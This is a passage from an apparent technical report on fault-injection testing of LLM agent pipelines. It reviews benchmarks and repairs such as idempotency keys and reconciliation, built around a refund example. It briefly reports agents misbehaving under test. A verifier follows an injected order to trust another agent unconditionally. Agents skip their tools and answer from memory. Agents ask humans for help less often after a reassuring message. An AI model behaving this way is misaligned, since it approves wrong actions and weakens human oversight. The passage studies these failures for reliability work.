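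Judging only the final answer is much easier. Yang and colleagues gave a language model the question, the true answer, the false answer and the agent's reply, and asked which answer the agent had adopted. The model agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 197 of 200 search runs. The shop can therefore use an automated judge that knows the planted value to check final answers, after testing the judge on a human-labelled sample. To find the step at which an agent first went wrong, the shop needs rules written for the specific fault, or people who read the runs. Any sample they read should include runs in which no contradiction surfaced, because an automated judge is most likely to report that nothing happened in those.

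## Comparing fault results with ordinary benchmark scores

A fault test requires more runs than an ordinary benchmark because every task needs both clean and faulted runs. The extra runs are worthwhile only if the shop learns something from them that it can't learn from the clean success rate. A lower score alone doesn't justify them, because it shows only that the faults were hard to handle. Almost any pipeline will complete fewer refunds if the order database stops responding.

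### What a fault test has to add

Suppose the shop is choosing between pipeline A, which completes 80% of refunds in clean runs, and pipeline B, which completes 70%. If a fault halves both rates, to 40% and 35%, the shop still prefers A. When every pipeline keeps the same share of its clean success rate, the clean scores already give the ranking under faults.

Three kinds of result would tell the shop something new:

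- Pipelines with similar clean scores differ under faults.
- The ranking changes, so that B does better than A once messages go wrong.
- The faults cause failures of a kind that clean runs do not produce.

Duplicate payments are the clearest example of a failure that fault injection can reveal and ordinary benchmarks miss. If the network never delivers a payment call twice during a benchmark, repeating the benchmark won't show that the payment service pays twice when this happens. It is harder to establish whether faults also reveal differences between systems or change their ranking, and published experiments have produced conflicting results.

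### Two models with similar clean scores

For their MCP-Injector experiment, Iannillo and colleagues gave 25 tasks to two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each model ran in three agent frameworks: the planning loop from the MCP-Bench benchmark, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and LangChain. They repeated each task three times under each of three conditions: no injector, an injector that did nothing, and faults drawn from the mined mix. GPT-4o-mini graded the resulting 1,350 runs.

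The faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a fall of 60%. Crashes and timeouts counted as zero, but they account for little of the drop, because the score still fell by 57% among runs that finished both with and without faults.

The two models scored within 0.25 points of each other without faults, which makes them a suitable pair for the comparison. Under faults, the larger model did not keep a detectably greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one did (p = 0.96). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in that share runs from −0.39 to 0.37. This is wide, given that the average score under faults was only about 0.40 of the fault-free average, so either model could have a large advantage.

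Iannillo and colleagues conclude that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance" for these two models. But the larger model wasn't noticeably better at these tasks without faults either, so the experiment can't support the phrase's suggestion that size helps with ordinary work but not with faults. Showing that would require two models with clearly different scores without faults.

The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. About half of that gap was already present in the clean runs, and chance could explain the rest.

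The frameworks differed a little more. LangChain lost 4.26 points under faults. Compared with LangChain, the planning loop lost 0.93 points more (p = 0.048) and OpenAI's framework lost 0.84 more (p = 0.074). Iannillo and colleagues did not correct these results for multiple comparisons, and the planning loop also had more faults per run, so they call the difference suggestive. The frameworks' behaviour after a failed call is more informative. The planning loop usually tried a different tool, while the other two more often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. A benchmark without injected faults would show little of this behaviour, because its tools seldom fail.

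### Good answers without tool evidence

Some faulted runs scored well because the agent had not relied on its tools. In one, the agent was supposed to convert units with a tool but did all the arithmetic from memory. The grader gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools.

Iannillo and colleagues counted a run as a "tool bypass" if it scored at least 4 for fulfilment and below 2 for tool use. They found 27 among the 450 runs with faults, 21 with the do-nothing injector and 16 with no injector. Bypasses occur without faults because an agent often decides whether to call a tool before it can know whether the tool works. A model that can convert miles to kilometres unaided may skip the tool whether or not it is faulty. In 17 of the 27 bypasses under faults, the agent made no tool call at all.

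Giving fulfilment credit to runs with a tool-use score below 2 makes a system look more fault-tolerant than it is. These runs earned 16% of all fulfilment credit under faults, compared with 5% in clean runs. Without their credit, faults reduce fulfilment by 63% instead of 58%.

A correct conversion from memory does no harm, but a refund should not be based on a guess. The shop can find this habit without injecting faults by checking in its clean runs whether an agent looked up each order before the payment went out.

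### Rankings that change

The best evidence of changed rankings comes from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults. In the faulty runs, a tool returns either an error message or wrong data, either on the first call only or on every call. The wrong data is meant to be noticeable, such as a negative price or a count of ten beside an empty list. Where a task offers alternative tools, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

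Zhu and colleagues tested nine models. The table shows the success rates of the five that did best in clean runs. The last column comes from a second set of runs, in which the prompt warned that tools might fail and explained what to do.

| Model | Clean | Error on first call only | Average of four faults | Same average, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 21.9% | 42.0% |
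| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 27.3% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 26.4% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 67.3% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

Faults nearly reverse the ranking of these five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes from first to last, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro go from the bottom to the top. The clean score still separates strong models from weak ones, since the other four models did worse than all five both in clean runs and on average under faults.

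The error on the first call is the most informative fault, because the agent only had to call the tool again to recover. DeepSeek V4 Pro retained 97% of its clean success rate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 retained only 64%. The 19-point gap between their success rates is far too large to be chance on 400 tasks. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.5% of these tasks, almost as many as in clean runs, so it was able to recover. This difference could not have appeared in ordinary runs, because nothing in them requires a retry.

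A model's ranking under faults therefore depends on its prompt. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fourth to first among the five models. The shop should compare models using the instructions its own agents will have.

An error in the benchmark may also account for part of the published gaps. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which reuses ToolMaze, reports that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, ToolMaze ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the history. To the model, the skipped calls looked as if they had run. A model that often writes several calls in one reply could have lost points for this reason, whether or not a fault was injected.

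Zhu and colleagues also compare model sizes, using the six open-weight models. For each tenfold increase in size, clean success rose by 17.85 percentage points, but the fault recovery rate rose by only 4.88 points. Unlike the models in the MCP-Injector experiment, these six have different clean scores, but the comparison still provides little evidence about the effect of size. Three of the six are Qwen models with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters, and all three completed about 42% of the clean tasks, so much of the trend must come from differences between model families.

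In MAS-FIRE, Jia and colleagues report a much larger reversal for Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables. One agent writes an answer, a judge checks it, and a third agent corrects it if the judge finds a mistake. In clean runs, the system solved 87.0% of 400 tasks with GPT-5 and 78.3% with DeepSeek-V3. Under a fault called "blind trust", it still solved 6.32% of the tasks it had solved in clean runs with GPT-5 (about 22 tasks) and 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3 (about 221).

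This fault put errors into the first agent's reasoning and also instructed the judge to trust that agent unconditionally. GPT-5 obeyed, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the answer anyway. The equivalent in the refund pipeline would be to order the verifier to approve every amount and then change 250 to 2500. A verifier that approves $2,500 is following its instructions, so the result measures obedience to a bad instruction more than how the verifier handles a corrupted message.

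GPT-5 did better under some of the other faults. For example, when MetaGPT's agents received a plan they could not carry out, the system kept 55.9% of its solved tasks with GPT-5 and 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3. The ranking of models can therefore depend on which fault is injected, but this is no reason to prefer a weaker model. Both models are now old.

In ReliabilityBench, Gupta compared two agent designs on 20 tasks: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which also has the agent review its own failures. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, ReAct scored slightly higher than Reflexion on the original wording of the tasks (97.5% against 96.3%) and stayed ahead under harder conditions.

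Gupta reports that faults lowered ReAct's score by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10.0. These figures need caution because the paper gives identical drops for rewording the tasks. In a separate test with mixed faults, the agents passed 77 of 80 runs, which suggests a much smaller effect. The tasks were so easy that faults could reveal little difference between two agent designs.

### Tasks that no agent could finish

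A low score under faults may also mean that the fault made the task impossible. This is a serious problem for the MCP-Injector results because permanent explicit errors, which affect every later tool call, make up 65.6% of its fault mix. Each task used the tools of a single server, so in those runs the agent had no working tool left.

The losses on individual tasks fit this explanation. Scores fell by 19% on a unit-conversion task, which a model can do unaided, by 82% on a task about national parks that needed a long chain of calls, and by 97% on one that needed live data about games. Even a more capable model can't remember data it has never seen, so impossible tasks would push both models' scores towards the same low value and could hide a real difference in how well they handle faults.

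ToolMaze deals with the problem through its scoring. If a tool fails permanently and the task has no other route, the agent succeeds by stopping and reporting the failure. But the standard prompt doesn't mention this rule. On such tasks with explicit errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 9% of the time under the standard prompt and 60% when the prompt told it to stop and report. The low score is therefore partly due to the model not having been told the rule. For the refund pipeline, the agents' instructions should include the rule before the test begins.

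*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every task solvable by always leaving at least one working route to the answer. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and the agent has to search for the tools it needs. A "blocked" run replaces some of the useful tools with ones that return an error, return a useless value or do a different job.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks without blocking, around 30% when only one route remained, and 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Longer routes can explain some of this drop, because accuracy generally fell with route length even without blocking, but impossible tasks can't explain it. To isolate the effect of the faults, a tester could remove the blocked tools and leave the same single route open. If the agent did just as badly, the difficulty would lie in finding the route, which a harder ordinary benchmark would also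 measure.

Wrong data probably has an effect of its own. When a replacement tool failed silently, agents passed the value it returned to a later call in 42.2% of cases, but they never did this with an explicit error message.

### Failures that begin in planning

Many agent failures are unrelated to broken tools or lost messages. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures in PlanBench-XL's unblocked runs, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never recovered. Before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward.

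Blocking made failures more frequent but didn't much change how the models failed. Among the failures that Liu and colleagues analysed, GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% without blocking and 80.6% with it, although its instructions said that every task was solvable. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 90.8% of its failures without blocking and 85.1% with it. An engineer could have learned how each model tends to fail from the runs without blocking alone.

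Studies of failures that nobody injected also point to planning and coordination. Cemri and colleagues (2025) derived a list of 14 failure modes from more than 150 recorded failures of multi-agent systems, according to *Aegis* (2025). The modes fall into three groups:

- specification issues, such as an agent that strays from its role;
- misalignment between agents, such as one that withholds important information from the others;
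- verification failures, such as skipping a necessary check.

*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes a slower kind of failure, in which a system deteriorates without an outside attack as its agents accumulate context and amplify one another's errors. A test that injects one fault into a short run would miss this.

The objection is strong against using fault tests alone, but it is weaker than it looks because a planning failure in one agent often reaches the next agent as a faulty message. For example, a test that deletes the return status from message 4 also covers the case where the worker agent leaves the status out. Only ordinary runs can show how often the worker does that.

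Testers can also inject the planning failures directly. *Aegis* does this by changing an agent's context or response to produce each of the 14 modes, and has built a collection of 9,533 runs this way. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests using the same list to measure coverage, meaning which known failures a set of fault tests has reproduced. For the refund pipeline, this check might show that the tests drop and corrupt every message but never make the verifier skip its comparison with the order record.

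### From test results to failures in use

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models. The MCP-Injector experiment used two models from one family, and ReliabilityBench used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. ToolMaze and PlanBench-XL included leading models from earlier in 2026, but not the strongest of late 2026. Rankings may go out of date quickly, since a few sentences of warning made Claude Sonnet 4.6 retry, and a later model may retry without them. A team that changes its model should repeat the comparison.

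These experiments also used benchmark tasks rather than pipelines in daily use. Gupta suggests that a system that scores 90% on a benchmark will manage 70–80% in production, but this rule of thumb rests on 20 simulated tasks, which is too little evidence to apply it to a pipeline that handles refunds.

The shop can test how well its results predict failures in live operation. Before release, it records how often refunds fail under each fault. It then multiplies each failure rate by how often that fault occurs in live operation. Suppose the worker's evidence goes missing in one refund in 10,000, and 90% of those refunds fail in the test. The order database returns an error in one refund in 100, and 10% of those fail. In 100,000 refunds, the shop should expect about nine failures from lost evidence and about 100 from database errors, even though a refund is far more likely to fail when evidence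 is lost.

After a few months, the shop can sort its real failed refunds by cause and compare the counts with these predictions. If database errors have caused 400 failures instead of the predicted 100, the test underestimated their effect, perhaps because a retry could clear the injected errors but not the real ones. The comparison should also include failures that the test did not predict. If most of these began with a bad plan in an otherwise normal run, the shop will learn more from studying failures in fault-free runs than from injecting more faults.

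## Repairing the pipeline and testing it again

The repair often belongs somewhere other than where the tester injected the fault. Suppose the shop changes the amount in message 4 to 2,500 and the customer receives 2,500 dollars. The shop injected the fault between the worker and the verifier, but the vulnerability is in the verifier, which didn't compare the amount with the order record. A tester can read the run forward from the known injection point, whereas an engineer investigating a failed refund from live operation first has to find where the fault began.

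### Finding the faulty part

Language models don't yet help much with that search. AgentChaosBench, which Zhang and colleagues built from their 275 recorded runs, tests whether a model can name the fault and the component responsible. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right component first in 31% of cases and included it in its top three in 45%. It got both the component and the type of fault right in 22%. When Zhang and colleagues ran it again on the same records, its first answer for the type of fault changed in 48% of cases, so an engineer should treat such an answer as a lead to check.

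Adding the record of a clean run helped identify some faults. For Qwen3-14B, it raised the share of cases with the right fault among the top three by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and by 35 for slow tools, because size and duration are easy to compare between runs. With corrupted tool output, the three models tested this way did 5 to 15 points worse, because a believable wrong value does not stand out from the ordinary differences between two runs. The shop should compare each message with the order record to trace a wrong amount.

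### Matching the repair to the failure

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of repair in 1,098 runs. Delivery protection resends missing messages and discards duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't. Without either, 106 runs failed. Delivery protection alone recovered 67.9% of these failures, and evidence protection alone recovered the other 32.1%.

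| Fault | Success without protection | Protection that worked | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost message | 0% | Delivery | 100% |
| Repeated message | 0% | Delivery | 100% |
| Missing content | 55.6% | Evidence | 100% |
| Content tied to the wrong item | 50.0% | Evidence | 100% |
| Old evidence replayed | 100% | None needed | 100% |

The 67.9% and 32.1% depend on how often each fault was injected, so they don't show which protection a given shop needs more. The more useful result is that the two protections handle different failures. Resending a message can't restore a field that the fault removes, and checking evidence can't carry out an action if the request for it never arrived.

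A repair also can't do better than the pipeline does without faults. On forum tasks, evidence protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when content was missing and from 33.3% to 77.8% when its meaning was altered. The clean runs also succeeded 77.8% of the time, so the repair removed the whole effect of both faults.

### Repairs for lost, late and repeated messages

The first protection against lost messages is a timeout. If message 4 hasn't arrived by its deadline, the verifier's runtime requests it again. The worker's runtime should then resend the saved message instead of rerunning the model's turn. The verifier's runtime also needs to record which messages it has processed, so that it can drop the first copy if it arrives after the resent one.

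For payments, the shop can give each refund a number, as described earlier. This number is an *idempotency key*, and it has to stay the same on every attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the action itself:

key = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period).

This formula gives a retry a different key if the model rewords a note in the payment call or if the retry falls into the next time period. It is safer for the runtime to assign a name such as "order 1182, refund 1" before the first attempt and attach it to every retry.

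Changing keys did cause duplicates in experiments by Li, in which agents retried requests that were still in transit. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key led to a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key did, as did both retries for which the agent made up a new key.

Some services don't accept keys, so the runtime has to check whether the payment went through before it retries. The check can miss the first request if it is still on its way, but waiting before checking can help. When requests took effect after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one effect in 99% of Li's episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait led to exactly one effect in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. With keys on every action and software to attach them, the success rate was 94% and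 the average episode took a minute and a half.

Before adding retries, the shop should check whether its software already retries without reporting this to the model. In Li's tests, hidden retries reduced the share of episodes with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%.

The tool interface gives little guidance on this. An MCP server can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but this hint includes neither a key nor a way to look up what happened, as Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. Of the 98,291 tools they surveyed, 26.0% had no hints. The shop therefore has to read the payment service's documentation.

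### A refund whose confirmation was lost

Suppose the decision agent sends message 6, the payment service pays the customer 250 dollars, and the confirmation is lost. The runtime gets a timeout, just as it would if the call had never arrived. Trofimov and Novikov describe three ways that acting before the outcome is known can go wrong.

| Response to the timeout | If the service had paid | If it had not |
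|---|---|---|
| Pay again without a key | The customer receives 500 dollars | The customer receives 250 dollars, as intended |
| Record the refund as paid | The record is right | The customer receives nothing |
| Reverse the payment | The refund is undone and can start again | The shop takes 250 dollars that it never paid |

The alternative is *reconciliation*, in which the runtime compares its own record with the service's after an interruption. For the refund, this works as follows:

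1. Before calling the service, the runtime saves an entry to disk: "order 1182, refund 1, 250 dollars, in progress".
2. It sends the payment call with that name as the key.
3. The service pays and stores the key with the result, but the confirmation is lost.
4. After the timeout, or after a crash and restart, the runtime finds the unfinished entry and asks the service about the key.
5. If the service has paid, the runtime marks the refund as finished. If the service has no record of a payment, the runtime sends the call again with the same key, which is safe even if the first call is still in transit. If the service doesn't answer, the runtime leaves the entry open and alerts an employee.

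Xu compared a runtime that had a saved record, stable keys and reconciliation with three simpler ones. In 200 trials, the runtime being tested either crashed after an action had taken effect or received the same request twice. The full runtime repeated none of the 200 actions, while each simpler one repeated 117. In a separate set of 100 trials, the response was lost or late, as in the refund example. The full runtime again repeated no actions, and each simpler one repeated 66. The other 34 were status changes that the target would not apply twice.

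Xu also tested a version that kept the record and the keys but had no reconciliation. It repeated no actions either, but in all 100 known crashes after an effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. In the shop, the customer would have the money, but the refund would stay open until somebody investigated. A test that counted only double payments would give both versions a perfect score.

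Some services return the original result when they receive a repeated key. With these services, the runtime can resend the call to learn the outcome without making a second payment, so it doesn't need a separate lookup.

The full runtime had about one-seventh the throughput of the simplest one. It completed 3.00 operations per second against 20.57 on Windows, and 41.94 against 318.81 on Linux. The difference matters for a system that handles many actions a second, but less for a single refund, since the median operation on Windows took only about 91 milliseconds longer and the agents themselves take seconds. The full runtime also does not mark an action as finished until it has saved evidence of it. When Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

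The zeros are good evidence that the design works as intended. They can't be used to estimate how often a live payment service would pay twice, because the trials reused 24 cases on single machines, with a target service that Xu had built.

### Repairs for wrong or incomplete content

For message 4, the runtime can check that the order number matches the task, that the amount and return status are present, and that the amount equals the price in the order record. If a check fails, the runtime should fetch the record again from the order database. Asking for another copy of the message doesn't help if the worker wrote 2,500, because the copy will contain the same number.

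A fresh lookup works only if the fault doesn't affect it too. Zhou and colleagues corrupted more and more of the evidence in a sequential workflow and in the flat one, which has an extra path that carries the evidence directly to the decision agent. The table shows how many runs out of 18 succeeded.

| What the corruption reached | Sequential, unprotected | Sequential, protected | Flat, unprotected | Flat, protected |
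|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first evidence handoff | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The handoff and the newly fetched evidence | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every evidence path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shop should therefore check what each backup has in common with the message it replaces. If a gateway corrupts message 4, a lookup that avoids the gateway will return the right price. If the order database itself wrongly holds 2,500, the verifier needs a separate source, such as the customer's original payment.

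### Voting among similar models

The shop might add two more verifiers and let the majority decide. If all three read the same message 4, with 2,500 in both the amount and the record, they will probably all approve it.

Verifiers can make the same mistakes as each other even when their evidence is correct. This problem also occurs in *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with similar training tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way.

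Programs written by language models also don't fail independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%.

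To see what this could mean for the shop, suppose each verifier misses 10% of wrong amounts. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would miss

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

With 0.43 of that improvement, the majority would miss about 6.9%. With three copies of one model, it would miss more than 7.8%.

Adding voters soon stops helping much if their errors are correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the same formula that applies to repeated runs of one task, in which N voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.3, eight voters are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above about 3.3.

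Using different models helps somewhat, but their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer or were both highly accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though part of the gap may come from giving weaker models a vote.

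*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more optimistic results. In classical theory, a group can agree reliably only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. In the paper's tests, groups with six faulty agents out of seven still reached the right answer to math questions in 70% to 90% of rounds. But the "faulty" agents were weaker models, and 63% to 71% of all the agents' answers were correct before they exchanged any messages, so most of the faulty agents must often have been right.

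In a harder test, only one agent in seven started with the right answer. The group still reached it every time when each vote was weighted by a confidence score computed from the model's internal activations. The test used ten selected questions per dataset. The method requires access to the activations and at least one agent that knows the answer. In the refund pipeline, no verifier can know the price if the only record it sees is wrong, so the shop would gain more from giving one verifier a second source than from adding two verifiers.

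### How an error message affects recovery

After a failed call, an agent must decide whether to retry, change the call or stop. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied how the way an error is presented affects this choice in 13 open models. They varied where the error appeared in the conversation, whether it came with a sentence of advice, and whether the failed call stayed in the history.

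The most striking result came from Llama-3.3-70B when no retry could succeed and the model should have stopped:

| What the model received | Stopped correctly |
|---|---|
| The original error in the tool's reply | 95% |
| Error and advice added to the user's earlier message, with the failed call removed | 2% |
| The same error and advice in a new user message, with the failed call kept | 100% |

The last two rows used identical words in different forms. Excluding the two Llama models, both forms performed almost equally well on average, so the shop has to test the presentation with its own model.

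The last form also improved results on ToolMaze, the benchmark of failing tools from the previous section. Success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It produced no measurable gain on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet.

The advice came from rules that recognised the wording of common errors. Woo and colleagues had finalised these rules before looking at ToolMaze. The rules produced the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. A team would miss this limitation if it tested its repair only on the error messages it used to write the rules.

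Woo and colleagues say advice to retry should be limited to calls that are safe to repeat, which excludes a payment without an idempotency key. For the refund, the runtime could write: "The outcome of this payment is unknown. Look up order 1182, refund 1, before taking any other action."

A reassuring message can do harm. Li added a safeguard with a message telling agents that it would check for an earlier effect before allowing an identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human for help in 3% of episodes with a late request, down from 12%. Since the safeguard couldn't detect requests in transit either, duplicates in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%.

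### Retesting the repair

A repair can fail on slightly different faults or cause new problems, so the retest has to cover more than the original failure. The shop should fix the test cases and the criteria for success before it looks at any results:

1. **Repeat the same fault.** Use the same tasks and injection point, with enough runs to detect the expected improvement. Check in the log that the fault arrived and that the repair responded to it. If the refund succeeds but the repair never acted, something else may explain the success.
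2. **Try fresh faults of the same class.** Somebody other than the author of the repair should choose them. If the repair was written for an amount of 2,500, the new faults could include 205, a missing return status or another customer's order. For an error message, they should include wording that the author hasn't seen.
3. **Disrupt the repair itself.** Lose the resent message too, corrupt the fresh lookup, or drop the service's answer about the key. The pipeline may be unable to finish the refund in these cases, but it should stop and alert an employee. The earlier tests for double payments also belong here, since a new retry can create duplicates.
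4. **Look for false alarms in clean runs.** Count how often the repair rejects a good message, fetches evidence unnecessarily or stops a valid refund. Use varied orders, including vouchers and partial returns. Xu's full runtime wrongly blocked none of 1,000 clean actions, but these came from only six cases.
5. **Measure the added cost.** Compare clean runs before and after the repair for time, model usage, tool calls and requests to employees. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, fetching evidence again only after a failed check used 13.3% to 15.4% fewer requests in clean runs than always fetching it again, with the same success rate.

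False alarms can outnumber the faults that a repair catches. Suppose one refund in 10,000 has a wrong amount, and a new check catches all of these errors but also stops one correct refund in 1,000. Employees would review about ten correct refunds for each wrong one. The check is worthwhile if a review takes a minute and a missed error costs the shop $2,250, but not if most of the wrong amounts are off by a few cents.
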